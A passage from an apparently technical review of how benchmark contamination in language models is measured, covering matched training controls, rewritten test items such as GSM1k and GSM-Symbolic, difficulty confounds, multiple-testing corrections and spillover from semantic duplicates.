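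The actual experiment tested four ways of leaking an item:

| What the model trained on | Average contrast | Range over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 | 0.90 to 1.07 |
| Paraphrased question, same answer | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.84 |
| Item with its words shuffled | 0.44 | 0.39 to 0.49 |
| Answer only | −0.01 | −0.08 to 0.10 |

In the answer-only row, the subtraction removed an apparent effect of 0.19. Three earlier runs without clean partners had produced similar gaps of 0.12 to 0.18. With 200 items in each group, chance differences between the groups have a standard error of √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1, so gaps of this size are not very surprising. Retraining on the same two groups would not remove such an imbalance.

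The order of the other three results is less certain. Only 138 of the 200 paraphrases passed the quality checks, so the model trained on paraphrases saw fewer items. Shihab and colleagues therefore do not treat the ranking as a causal comparison of the four kinds of leak. They also point out that SQuAD may have been in Pythia's original training data, in which case the contrasts measure the effect of four additional copies. A lower prediction error does not always mean more correct answers, so these figures can't be converted into accuracy points.

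The choice of items contributed more uncertainty than the training seed. For a single seed, the 95% interval from resampling items extended roughly 0.2 to 0.3 either side of the estimate, while the standard deviation between seeds was below 0.1. Small differences between seeds are expected in short runs that share a checkpoint, and longer runs may vary more.

### Matching the training that follows exposure

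A well-matched pair can still give a misleading result if researchers measure it at only one stage. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* continued pre-training four public base models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens each of web text, code and mathematics. In the contaminated versions, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test items from GSM8K and from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

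The contaminated 1.5-billion-parameter model scored well above its clean partner on GSM8K while the test items were in its training data, then dropped back to the clean model's level. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, the five copies of the test items made no consistent, measurable difference in any of the models. An evaluator testing them at that point would probably have judged the leak harmless.

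The researchers then trained the models further on each benchmark's separate training problems, either by fine-tuning on worked solutions or by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Neither method used test items, and both models in a pair received the same kind of further training. The contaminated models now led by more than 2 points, and by up to 4, in every reported case except the smallest model on GSM8K after fine-tuning. Traces of the leak had apparently remained after the clean pre-training without affecting the score.

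Each of these gaps is uncertain on its own. The study's error bars treat the two scores as independent. For the 1,319 test items in GSM8K, at 50% accuracy, that gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.8 points for the gap, so a lead of 2 or 3 points could be chance. A paired analysis of the same answers would probably give narrower intervals. The error bars also leave out variation between training runs. The gap reappeared in nearly all the models, on both benchmarks, which is the best evidence that it is real.

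If later training can reveal a hidden effect of contamination, both models need the same later training before they are compared. Suppose a clean and a contaminated model both score 50% after pre-training, and the same fine-tuning raises the clean model to 60% and the contaminated one to 63%. The effect of contamination is then 3 points. Comparing the fine-tuned contaminated model with the clean base model would give 13 points, and comparing the contaminated base model with the fine-tuned clean one would give −10.

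No general rule can correct for unmatched training, because its effect varies. Yang and colleagues' code models showed no significant benefit from their leak after fine-tuning. In Schaeffer and colleagues' models, fine-tuning helped or hurt depending on the number of leaked copies. Evaluators who want to know how a leak affects a finished chatbot need to take both models through the whole training process before scoring them.

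Matched controls are harder to build for reinforcement learning than for fine-tuning, where both models can train on identical text. In this study's reinforcement learning runs, each model wrote 16 answers to every problem and learned from those, so the contaminated and clean models trained on different text even when they had the same problems and rewards. Researchers can match the problems, the reward rules and the number of updates, but the answers still differ, partly because of the leak. The differences caused by the leak belong in the measured effect.

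### One clean model or two halves

A clean-contaminated pair and two complementary halves both take two training runs, but they handle a general difference between the runs differently. Let *e* be the exposure effect, and suppose that one run turns out *g* points better at everything. The three designs then estimate:

- every item planted in the better run, none in the other: *e* + *g*
- half the items planted in the better run, with the difference-in-differences: (*e* + *g*) − *g* = *e*
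- complementary halves: ½[(*e* + *g*) + (*e* − *g*)] = *e*

They also differ in precision. Suppose the difference between the two models' results on an item has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the benchmark has 400 items.

| Design | Planted items | General difference between runs | Standard error from items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and contaminated pair | 400 in one model | Remains | 1.5 |
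| The same pair with held-out items | 200 in one model | Cancels | 3.0 |
| Complementary halves | 200 in each model | Cancels | 1.5 |

Using complementary halves gives an estimate twice as precise as the difference-in-differences because every item helps measure the exposure effect. In a pair with held-out items, half of the items are used only to measure *g*.

The drawback of complementary halves is that neither model is clean, so researchers can't tell what the benchmark score would have been without a leak, and spillover is hard to notice. If training on half A raises accuracy on half B by 1 point, and vice versa, the estimate is 1 point too low. LeakScale avoids this problem because its answers are random and chance accuracy is known. With a real benchmark, researchers would need a third, clean run to check for spillover.

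A clean model also requires fewer training runs when researchers want to compare many kinds of leak, because it can serve as the control for all of them. With four kinds of leak and five seeds, Shihab and colleagues needed 25 runs, 20 contaminated and 5 clean, while complementary halves would have taken 40.

Adapters and short continuations make it practical to train many models, but they can only measure exposure late in training. Pre-training from scratch takes far more compute. Schaeffer and colleagues trained a separate model for each number of copies because this gives tighter control than mixing several duplication counts in one run, and they say the compute required limited the size of their models.

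In both designs, chance affects which exposed items a run memorises. Researchers have to repeat the whole comparison with new seeds to average this out. If the estimated effect has a standard deviation of 2 points across pairs of runs, five pairs reduce the standard error from this source to 2/√5, or about 0.9 points, but require ten runs. A simpler check is to train a second clean model with another seed, which takes only one more run. Any difference between the two clean models must have arisen without a leak.

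## Rewritten test items as the control and the problem of difficulty

Evaluators who cannot train a clean model commonly rewrite the benchmark's items or write new ones of the same type, test the model on both sets, and attribute any drop in accuracy to contamination. If a model solves 80% of the original items and 72% of the new ones, they conclude that contamination added 8 points to its benchmark score.

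Rewritten items stand in for items the model has not seen in training. The drop in score from the original items to the rewritten ones equals the effect of exposure only if both sets are equally hard and exposure to the originals does not help the model answer the rewritten items.

### Ways to rewrite an item

An invented example shows the main kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Item |
|---|---|
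| None (original) | A baker packs 12 rolls in a box. How many rolls are in 5 boxes? |
| Paraphrase | Each box from a bakery holds 12 rolls. How many rolls do 5 boxes hold? |
| New names and numbers | A florist puts 35 tulips in a crate. How many tulips are in 18 crates? |
| New structure | A baker packs 12 rolls in a box. How many boxes does she need for 100 rolls? |
| Newly written item | Omar saves 15 dollars a week. How many weeks will it take him to save 120 dollars? |

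The paraphrase is about as hard as the original, but it has the same answer, so a model that memorised "60" can still get it right. New numbers make the memorised answer useless, but 35 × 18 is harder to calculate than 12 × 5. The item with a new structure needs division and rounding up. The newly written item has the least in common with the original, and the writer has only their own judgement to keep it equally difficult.

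*VarBench* (2024) changes values in questions about school science, common sense and popular misconceptions, as well as in GSM8K's arithmetic problems. Models struggled with the altered questions, but the paper describes this only as a possible sign that they had seen the originals.

### What the drop in accuracy contains

Suppose a clean model would score *a* on the original items. The rewritten items are *d* points harder for it, so it would score *a* − *d* on those. Training on the originals adds *t* points on the original items and *k* points on the rewritten ones. The contaminated model then scores:

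- on the original items: *a* + *t*
- on the rewritten items: *a* − *d* + *k*

Subtracting the second score from the first gives the gap that an evaluator measures:

gap = *t* − *k* + *d*

Here *t* is the average exposure effect and *k* is spillover to the rewritten items. The table gives some cases with *a* = 60.

| *t* | *k* | *d* | Score on originals | Score on rewritten items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
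| 8 | 0 | 0 | 68 | 60 | 8 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | 68 | 66 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | −2 | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 68 | 58 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 60 | 56 | 4 |

The gap matches the exposure effect only in the top row. With *t* = 8, *k* = 6 and *d* = −2, the leak adds 8 points to the benchmark score, but the gap is zero because most of the benefit carries over to the rewritten items, which are also slightly easier. With *t* = 0 and *d* = 4, a clean model appears contaminated because the rewritten items are harder.

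Two scores cannot determine three unknowns. But if *d* is known and exposure does not hurt performance on the rewritten items, *t* is at least the gap minus *d*. This lower bound can fail when a rewrite reverses the answer. In the WinoGrande pairs, for example, training on one sentence made Hubble's contaminated models worse at the other.

In a 2024 workshop paper, *Confounders in Instance Variation*, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues studied how rewriting test items changes their difficulty. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models on addition and varied the test in two ways, by changing the numbers and by rephrasing the question. Addition suits this purpose because some of the difficulty is visible in the numbers. For example, 37 + 48 requires carrying, unlike 30 + 40.

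They conclude that either change can make items harder, which adds to the drop expected from removing contamination, or easier, which can cancel that drop and make the contamination undetectable. Results from one narrow task cannot establish how large *d* is on other benchmarks, but they show that the sign of *d* can't be assumed. In their study of score correction, Wei and colleagues cite this work when they warn that paraphrased controls are synthetic and may introduce confounders.

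Evaluators disagree about which sign of the gap indicates contamination. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, had several copies of a model each delete parts of a question, reword it and add noise, then gave the combined result to another copy to answer. They treat higher scores on this version than on the faithfully transmitted question as a sign of contamination, because they think the scattered cues combine to trigger a memory of the item. In the identity, that is a negative gap, which easier wording can also produce, and several rewordings side by side may make a question clearer. If both a drop and a rise count as evidence of contamination, an uncontaminated model is unlikely to pass.

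### New problems in the style of GSM8K

The most careful attempt to keep *d* near zero is probably GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new school mathematics problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of solution steps and wrote a new one with the same number. Other annotators then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any whose answers didn't match. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the quality checks. Their answers were slightly larger than GSM8K's, so the researchers dropped 170 more problems to bring the two distributions closer.

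They then tested whether the two sets were alike:

- Nineteen annotators tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among four from GSM8K. They succeeded 21.8% of the time in 1,205 attempts, when guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, and averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets.

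These checks make a large difference in difficulty unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. The standard deviations in the timed test were 0.93 and 1.11 problems. If those describe the spread between annotators, the difference of 0.29 has a standard error of about 0.39, and the test can't rule out that people were a tenth slower on GSM1k. The two clean models measure *d* most directly, because they give the difficulty for a model instead of a person. But both are weak at mathematics, and if a model fails nearly every problem, its scores can't show that one set is slightly harder.

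The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did better on GSM1k. With sets of this size and accuracy near 80%, the choice of items alone gives the difference a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could easily explain a drop of 2 points but not one of 8. If GSM1k is slightly easier, as the timed test suggests, *d* is negative and the drops understate *t* − *k*.

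Even with *d* near zero, the drop may not come from leaked test items. Zhang, Da and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test set. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but assigned the test set a relatively low probability. The Llemma models, whose public training data contained a few GSM8K items, had almost no drop.

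The researchers suggest that developers may have trained on data resembling the benchmark, or chosen the version of a model that scored best on it. Either would raise the score on GSM8K more than on GSM1k, even if no test item was in the training data. A model that does worse on GSM1k could still be capable. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k but solved more than half of its problems.

### New numbers in the same problems

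In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with variable names and numbers, and set conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a whole number. They generated 50 variants from each template, which gave 50 sets of 100 questions. They reviewed ten variants of every template by hand, and looked again at any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

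Twenty-one of 25 models scored higher on the 100 originals than on a typical set of variants. The table shows a few of the results in percent.

| Model | Originals | Average over variants | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 48.0 | 41.1 | 6.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88.0 | 82.1 | 5.9 |
| Gemma2-27B-it | 92.0 | 88.3 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 0.1 |
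| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | −1.5 |

Changing only the names kept accuracy much closer to the original score than changing the numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues offer contamination and weak reasoning as possible explanations for the drops. The pattern also fits a third explanation, that the new numbers made the problems harder.

The researchers considered whether larger numbers made the variants harder. The variants have more three-digit answers than the originals and fewer with one or two digits, but the tested models could add and multiply numbers of that size almost perfectly. In its own worked solutions, Gemma2-9B-it got 98.9% of calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. This small difference grows over a whole problem. If a problem takes four calculations and any error makes the answer wrong, the chance of getting all four right falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. Arithmetic errors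 alone could then account for about 2 points of a drop in accuracy.

Another objection concerns the significance test. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample *t*-test, which tests whether the average of the 50 variant scores differs from the original score and treats the original score as exact. Phi-2's variant scores had a standard deviation of 3.56 points, so their average has a standard error of 0.5 points, and even a small difference looks significant. But the original score of 53% comes from 100 questions and has a standard error of 5 points. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argued for a two-sample test, which allows for uncertainty in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under that test's assumptions.

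They reject the assumptions, though. In their view, a model that truly understood a problem would solve every variant of it or none, so its answers shouldn't be treated as weighted coin tosses. This is a reasonable position on whether models reason reliably, but it doesn't help to measure contamination, because an uncontaminated model can also be inconsistent.

A two-sample test also ignores the link between an original question and its 50 variants. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) accounted for this link in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They reran 20 open models and fitted a statistical model in which every template has its own baseline difficulty, then resampled whole templates 2,000 times to get confidence intervals. Only 8 of the 20 models had a significant change in accuracy, before any correction for multiple tests.

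They also found that the variants contain systematically larger numbers than the original questions. To measure this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in each question:

γ = Σ log₁₀(*n*)

A question with the numbers 12, 5 and 300 has γ = 1.08 + 0.70 + 2.48 = 4.26. A variant with 48, 7 and 650 has γ = 5.34. When Długosz and colleagues included γ in the statistical model, half of the remaining significant results were no longer significant. Part of the apparent effect of unfamiliar questions was therefore a positive *d*.

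The result also depended on the prompt, which contained eight solved examples. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant when the researchers rewrote the examples in any of four other ways, two of which asked for a short program instead of a worked answer. An effect of exposure that appears only with one style of prompt is a weak basis for correcting a benchmark score, although a loss of significance does not prove that the effect vanished.

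### Rewrites that change the problem itself

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) used 279 of the hardest problems in MATH to compare mild and severe changes. Annotators wrote a simple variant of each, which the original method still solves, and a hard variant, in which a small edit makes that method fail. On the hard variants, o1-mini lost 16.5 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 12.9.

Drops of this size are well beyond sampling error for 279 problems. But a hard variant generally needs a more advanced method than the original, so *d* is positive by design. In some wrong answers, the models applied the original method where it no longer worked, which suggests that they relied on familiar solutions. The size of the drop still can't show how much a leak of the original problems raised the score. The simple variants are the better control for that, although a memorised method would also help with them.

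Unclear wording can raise *d* as well. Mirzadeh and colleagues made another set of questions by adding a clause that seems relevant but should not affect the answer. In a problem about counting kiwis, for example, they added that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on the ordinary variants to 63.1% on the new set.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions with added clauses were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 questions. Accuracy again fell sharply. GPT-5.5, a model from another developer, then checked whether a sensible reader might take each clause into account, and classified only 117 clauses as irrelevant. On those 117 questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, with no drop distinguishable from zero.

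The drop also disappeared for GPT-4o, one of the models in the original study, so better models cannot be the whole explanation. Most of the original drop probably came from ambiguous questions. A second automated checker kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, so it is uncertain which clauses should be kept, but the drops were near zero with either selection. The 117 questions are too few to rule out a real drop of a few points.

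School arithmetic is now nearly useless for detecting contamination in newer models. A model that would solve 97% of GSM8K without having seen it can gain at most 3 points from a leak, which is less than the uncertainty in most of these comparisons. If such a model scores the same on the original and rewritten items, its score is hardly inflated, but it may still have trained on the test. Exposure can raise scores more on harder benchmarks, but equally hard variants of their items are more difficult to write.

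### Testing many models at once

Contamination studies usually test a dozen or more models, and some uncontaminated ones will score lower on the rewritten problems by chance. In *MATHCONSTRUCT*, Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 121 competition problems that ask for a mathematical object with certain properties, such as a matrix. To check for contamination, they had GPT-4o rephrase the problems and compared the scores of 12 models on both versions. Only o1-mini stood out, scoring 4.0 points higher on the original wording, with an interval of ±3.6 points at two standard errors.

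Taken alone, this result is significant, with a *p*-value of about 0.03. But if all 12 models were clean and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/12 ≈ 0.004. With a standard error of 1.8 points, a gap would have to be about 5.2 points to be significant. The 4.0-point gap is smaller than that, and Balunović and colleagues report that it is no longer significant.

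This doesn't rule out contamination in o1-mini. The stricter threshold makes real effects harder to detect, and a true gap of 4 points would fall short of it more than half the time. A researcher who suspected o1-mini in advance could have tested it alone, or used more problems. The test also can't detect one likely form of exposure. Many of the benchmark's problems are altered versions of competition problems, so a model trained on the competition's official solution would probably have an advantage with both wordings, which would appear equally in *t* and *k* and cancel.

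The 12 tests are not really independent, because every model answers the same two sets of questions. If GPT-4o's rephrasings happened to be harder, all 12 models would tend to do worse on them. Correcting for the number of models does not account for this shared error. Similarly, the lower scores of 21 of 25 models on GSM-Symbolic could reflect widespread contamination or a single set of harder variants.

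### Correcting for difficulty

The simplest correction is to measure the same gap in a clean model and subtract it, much like the difference-in-differences between exposed and held-out items:

(*t* − *k* + *d*) − *d* = *t* − *k*

This removes *d* but not *k*, and it works only if the rewrite adds the same difficulty for both models. Larger numbers might lower a weak model's score by 6 points and a strong model's by 1. If the only clean model is old and weak, subtracting its 6-point gap would hide up to 5 points of the exposure effect in the strong model.

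*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) uses many reference models instead of one. It records each reference model's score on the original benchmark and on a comparison set, which can be a rephrased version, newly written items or another benchmark for the same task. It then fits a curve that predicts the original benchmark score from the comparison score, and checks whether the tested model is above the curve. Balunović and colleagues modelled their rephrasing test on this work.

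Suppose reference models that score 50%, 60% and 70% on the rewritten items score 55%, 64% and 73% on the originals. A tested model scores 60% on the rewritten items and 70% on the originals. Its raw gap is 10 points, but a normal model of the same ability would have a gap of 4, so the corrected gap is 6 points. The curve can bend, so *d* can differ between weak and strong models.

The reference models must be clean, however, or at least less contaminated than the tested one. Using the subscript *r* for a typical reference model of similar ability, the method estimates:

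corrected gap = (*t* − *k* + *d*) − (*t*ᵣ − *k*ᵣ + *d*ᵣ)

If every model trained on the same leaked pages, the reference models' scores are inflated too, and the correction removes the effect it is meant to find. ConStat can therefore show that a model's score is unusually inflated compared with others, which is enough for ranking them but can understate how much the score is inflated. ConStat has flagged models from the Mistral, Llama and Yi families. Wei and colleagues' warning about confounders applies to its reference models as well as to paraphrases, since nobody randomly assigned the models to be clean or contaminated.

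Human checks, as in GSM1k, do not need a clean model, and they catch wrong answers, ambiguous wording and large changes in difficulty. But people and models find different things hard. A person with a calculator would barely notice the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic's variants, but the number of digits affects how a model splits a number into tokens and how often it has seen that number. Equal human solve rates are therefore only indirect evidence that *d* is zero for a model.

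Writing many variants of each item reduces noise, though less than one might expect. Suppose a benchmark has *n* original items and *m* variants of each, with no contamination and no difference in difficulty. Let *v* be the average variance of a model's result between versions of the same item. The standard error of the gap is then:

SE = √[ *v*(1 + 1/*m*) / *n* ]

With *v* = 0.1 and 100 items, one variant per item gives a standard error of 4.5 points, and 50 variants per item give 3.2. Adding more barely helps, because there is still only one original of each item. Using 400 items with one variant each reduces the standard error to 2.2 points, with 400 variants instead of 5,000. GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 questions therefore measure a model's variability well but its gap much less precisely.

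Using more variants does not remove *d* either. If the template draws from larger numbers than the original used, the average over 50 variants precisely estimates performance on harder questions. Researchers can match the numbers more closely by choosing variants with the same γ as the original, but other differences in difficulty may remain.

### An assessment of 20 rewriting strategies

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested rewriting on models they had contaminated themselves. They started with 14 models and kept the 10 that passed three contamination tests on all five benchmarks. They then fine-tuned each model on each benchmark in two ways. In the mild version, they mixed the test items with 20,000 ordinary instruction samples and trained for one pass. In the intensive version, they trained for three passes on the test items alone.

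For each way of rewriting a benchmark, they calculated two scores by comparing results item by item:

- fidelity: the share of items on which the clean model's result (right or wrong) is the same for the original and the rewritten version
- resistance: the share of rewritten items on which the clean and the contaminated model have the same result

These are closely related to *d* and *k*. Accuracy can't change by more than the share of items whose results change, so *d* lies within ±(1 − fidelity), and the change in accuracy on the rewritten items lies within ±(1 − resistance). The table shows the MMLU scores under intensive contamination as percentages of changed results, averaged over the 10 models.

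| Rewriting strategy | Changed by rewriting, clean model (%) | Changed by contamination, rewritten items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.8 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 6.5 | 14.1 |
| Translating to Chinese and back | 12.8 | 13.5 |
| MPA (a combination of six changes) | 31.4 | 11.1 |
| New question analysing the same concept | 33.4 | 3.6 |

A good control would have low figures in both columns. Swapping in synonyms hardly changes which questions a clean model can answer, but contamination still affects the results almost as much as it does without rewriting. New questions about the same concept avoid most of the contamination, but they change a third of the clean model's results, so they may test something else.

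Sun and colleagues found that none of the 16 strategies that aim to preserve a question's meaning was significantly more resistant to contamination than the unchanged questions on all five benchmarks. The four strategies that generate questions with a new meaning were more resistant on both of the benchmarks where they were tried, but their fidelity was low.

Some rewrites were faulty because they changed the question. MPA rewords an item, adds a scenario and extra wrong options, and reorders the options. It turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer incorrect. Another strategy replaced a question about the products of a simple acid-base reaction with one about how that reaction compares with others.

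On RepliQA, a benchmark about invented people and places, every strategy had a fidelity above 0.95, probably because a clean model gets most of these questions wrong in any wording and so has few right answers to lose. Translation into Chinese seems to do well on both measures, with a fidelity of 0.962 and a resistance of 0.959 under intensive contamination, but high fidelity is easy to achieve on this benchmark.

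Comparing results item by item also reveals changes that don't show up in average accuracy. If rewriting 100 items turns 15 right answers into wrong ones and 15 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same and *d* is zero, but fidelity is only 0.70. That may be acceptable for correcting an average score, but not for deciding which individual items a model has memorised, because the comparison would be misleading for 30 of the 100 items.

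Some of the changed results probably come from the extra fine-tuning itself, which the clean models did not get. For mild contamination, a control model fine-tuned only on the 20,000 ordinary samples would show how many do.

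## When exposure also helps rewritten and held-out items

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, contamination affected results on questions reworded with synonyms almost as much as on the original questions. Training on some items can also raise accuracy on unseen items from the same benchmark. Either kind of spillover raises the control group's score, so evaluators underestimate the effect of contamination.

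Suppose training on half of a benchmark adds *t* points on that half and *s* points on the other, equally difficult half. Comparing the halves within the contaminated model gives:

seen − unseen = *t* − *s*

The comparison misses a share *s*/*t* of the effect. With *t* = 10 and *s* = 9, an evaluator would measure 1 point and miss 90% of the effect. Adding more items would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this bias. Spillover to rewritten items, the *k* in the gap *t* − *k* + *d*, lowers the estimate in the same way.

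### Reworded tasks in LeakScale

LeakScale measures spillover to rewritten items directly, because Singh scored both adapters on every version of every task. The two rewritten versions are a paraphrase and a structural rewrite, which renames every table and column in the SQL tasks and the record fields in the Python tasks. Neither adapter trained on the rewritten versions.

The table shows the exposure effect on each version. The last two columns show the gap an evaluator without a control model would find, which is the exposed adapter's accuracy on the originals minus its accuracy on the rewritten tasks. All figures are in percentage points.

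| Model and language | Effect, original | Effect, paraphrase | Effect, structural rewrite | Original minus paraphrase | Original minus structural rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 | −0.87 | 4.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 | 0.10 | 5.04 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
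| Average | 6.33 | 6.28 | 4.05 | −0.18 | 2.36 |

Exposure raised accuracy by 6.33 points on the original tasks and by 6.28 on the paraphrases. If unexposed accuracy were the same on both versions, subtracting paraphrase accuracy from original accuracy would give a gap of 0.05 points, less than 1% of the effect. Unexposed accuracy was nearly the same here, averaging 24.87% on the originals and 25.10% on the paraphrases, because a model without the answer can only guess. Even this small difference makes the gap slightly negative. On an ordinary benchmark, a difference in difficulty between the two versions could easily be larger than the gap itself.

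On average across the four cases, the structural rewrites would have revealed a little over a third of the effect of exposure. They would have revealed none of it for Mistral on SQL and Gemma on Python, because the effect carried over fully to the rewrites. In the other two cases, the effect fell by about half or more. Neither the model nor the language explains this pattern.

LeakScale's design makes it easy for the effect of exposure to carry over to rewritten items, because both rewrites keep the meaningless key that determines the answer. Half of the training examples that contained the answers showed only the key and the four options, without the rest of the task. A model that has linked the key to the answer can therefore answer a rewritten item without recognising its wording. Ordinary benchmark items have no such key, so paraphrasing them may remove more of the effect.

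### Reworded test items in the training data

Spillover also occurs in the other direction, from reworded items in the training data to the originals in the benchmark. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on paraphrased and translated test items, which searches for matching text miss, and the models' scores on the original benchmarks rose. *Excess Separability* (2026) concludes from these results that searching for overlapping text cannot be a complete solution, even for someone who has the whole corpus.

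Models that take images as well as text show the same effect. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) used GPT-4o to write three paraphrases of each benchmark question and kept the one that shared the fewest five-word sequences with the original. Two models trained on these paraphrases got inflated scores on the original questions.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of test items. They count a training sample as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, even if the sample poses a more general problem.

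The researchers searched all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and a random 1% of its pre-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each test item, they took 100 of the closest matches from each of five datasets and had a language model judge whether they were duplicates. A stronger model then checked the flagged pairs.

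Every item in MBPP had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the items in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems. The usual cleaning methods would have missed nearly all of these duplicates. OpenAI's 50-character rule for GPT-4 removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones, and no other method did better on CodeForces.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the corpus and their judge missed some duplicates. But false positives could inflate the figures, since a single duplicate match is enough to count an item as contaminated. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of unrelated pairs has about a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 such pairs. Errors at that rate can't explain the MBPP result, where about 40% of the close matches were duplicates, but the CodeForces figure is less secure.

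The definition of a duplicate is also broad. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements but the same algorithm. For example, the task in one MBPP item is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a binary string. Its duplicate was the common textbook exercise of finding the run of adjacent numbers with the largest sum. Many people would call practising that exercise ordinary study, not contamination.

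### Training on half of a benchmark

To measure the effect of semantic duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues randomly split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half of each, and tested it on the original items from both halves. They used 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, where the model has to identify the killer from two suspects, along with 1,000 logic grid puzzles from ZebraLogic and 427 programming exercises from MBPP. Some versions were trained on exact copies of the items and others on semantic duplicates. For MuSR, the duplicates were new stories written from the same underlying facts.

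The table gives the change from the original model's accuracy in percentage points.

| Benchmark and training items | Seen half | Unseen half | Seen minus unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | 0.6 |
| MuSR, new stories | +19.8 | +20.2 | −0.4 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | 5.0 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | +2.3 | −0.7 | 3.0 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | 14.2 |
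| MBPP, semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | 1.5 |

On MuSR, the unseen half would be a very poor control for measuring the total effect of the training. The model gained 21.9 points on the exact items it had trained on, but comparing the two halves would have given an estimate of only 0.6 points.

Olmo 3 may have learned how to solve murder mysteries. It trained on the items together with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. In a shorter run with exact copies, Olmo 3's accuracy reached 87.1% with Claude's solutions and 82.5% with solutions by GPT-4.1 mini. Part of the gain therefore depended on the quality of the reasoning rather than on having seen the items.

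The exposure effect on MuSR is about 22 points when the control is a model with no extra training. It is probably close to zero if the control trains on an equal number of other murder mysteries, since a model that trained on the other half would presumably have scored about 87% on this half. Dubey's independent texts and the in-domain text in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* also produced most of the gain that the test text did.

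To check whether similar text could explain the gains, Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the corpus samples that were closest to the benchmark items without being duplicates. Accuracy barely changed on MuSR (from 66.0% to 68.6% or 65.3%, depending on the source of the samples) and on MBPP (from 46.4% to 48.8%). On ZebraLogic it fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. They conclude that similarity of topic is not enough to explain the gains.

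This control is weaker for MuSR than it sounds, because the closest samples had a similarity of only about 0.4 out of a maximum of 1, and the researchers found no problems like MuSR's among them. The comparison rules out a benefit from extra fine-tuning in general, but it can't show what training on newly written murder mysteries would have done.

Spiesberger and colleagues used control benchmarks to see whether the gains reached related tasks, but these benchmarks have problems too. For MuSR they used TrueDetective, another set of mysteries. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, and guessing gives about 24%. A model scoring that close to chance could reason somewhat better without getting more answers right. For ZebraLogic they used ARC-Challenge, which tests science knowledge, not logic. Neither score changed much, but the researchers acknowledge that this is only weak evidence that the gains didn't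 reach related tasks.

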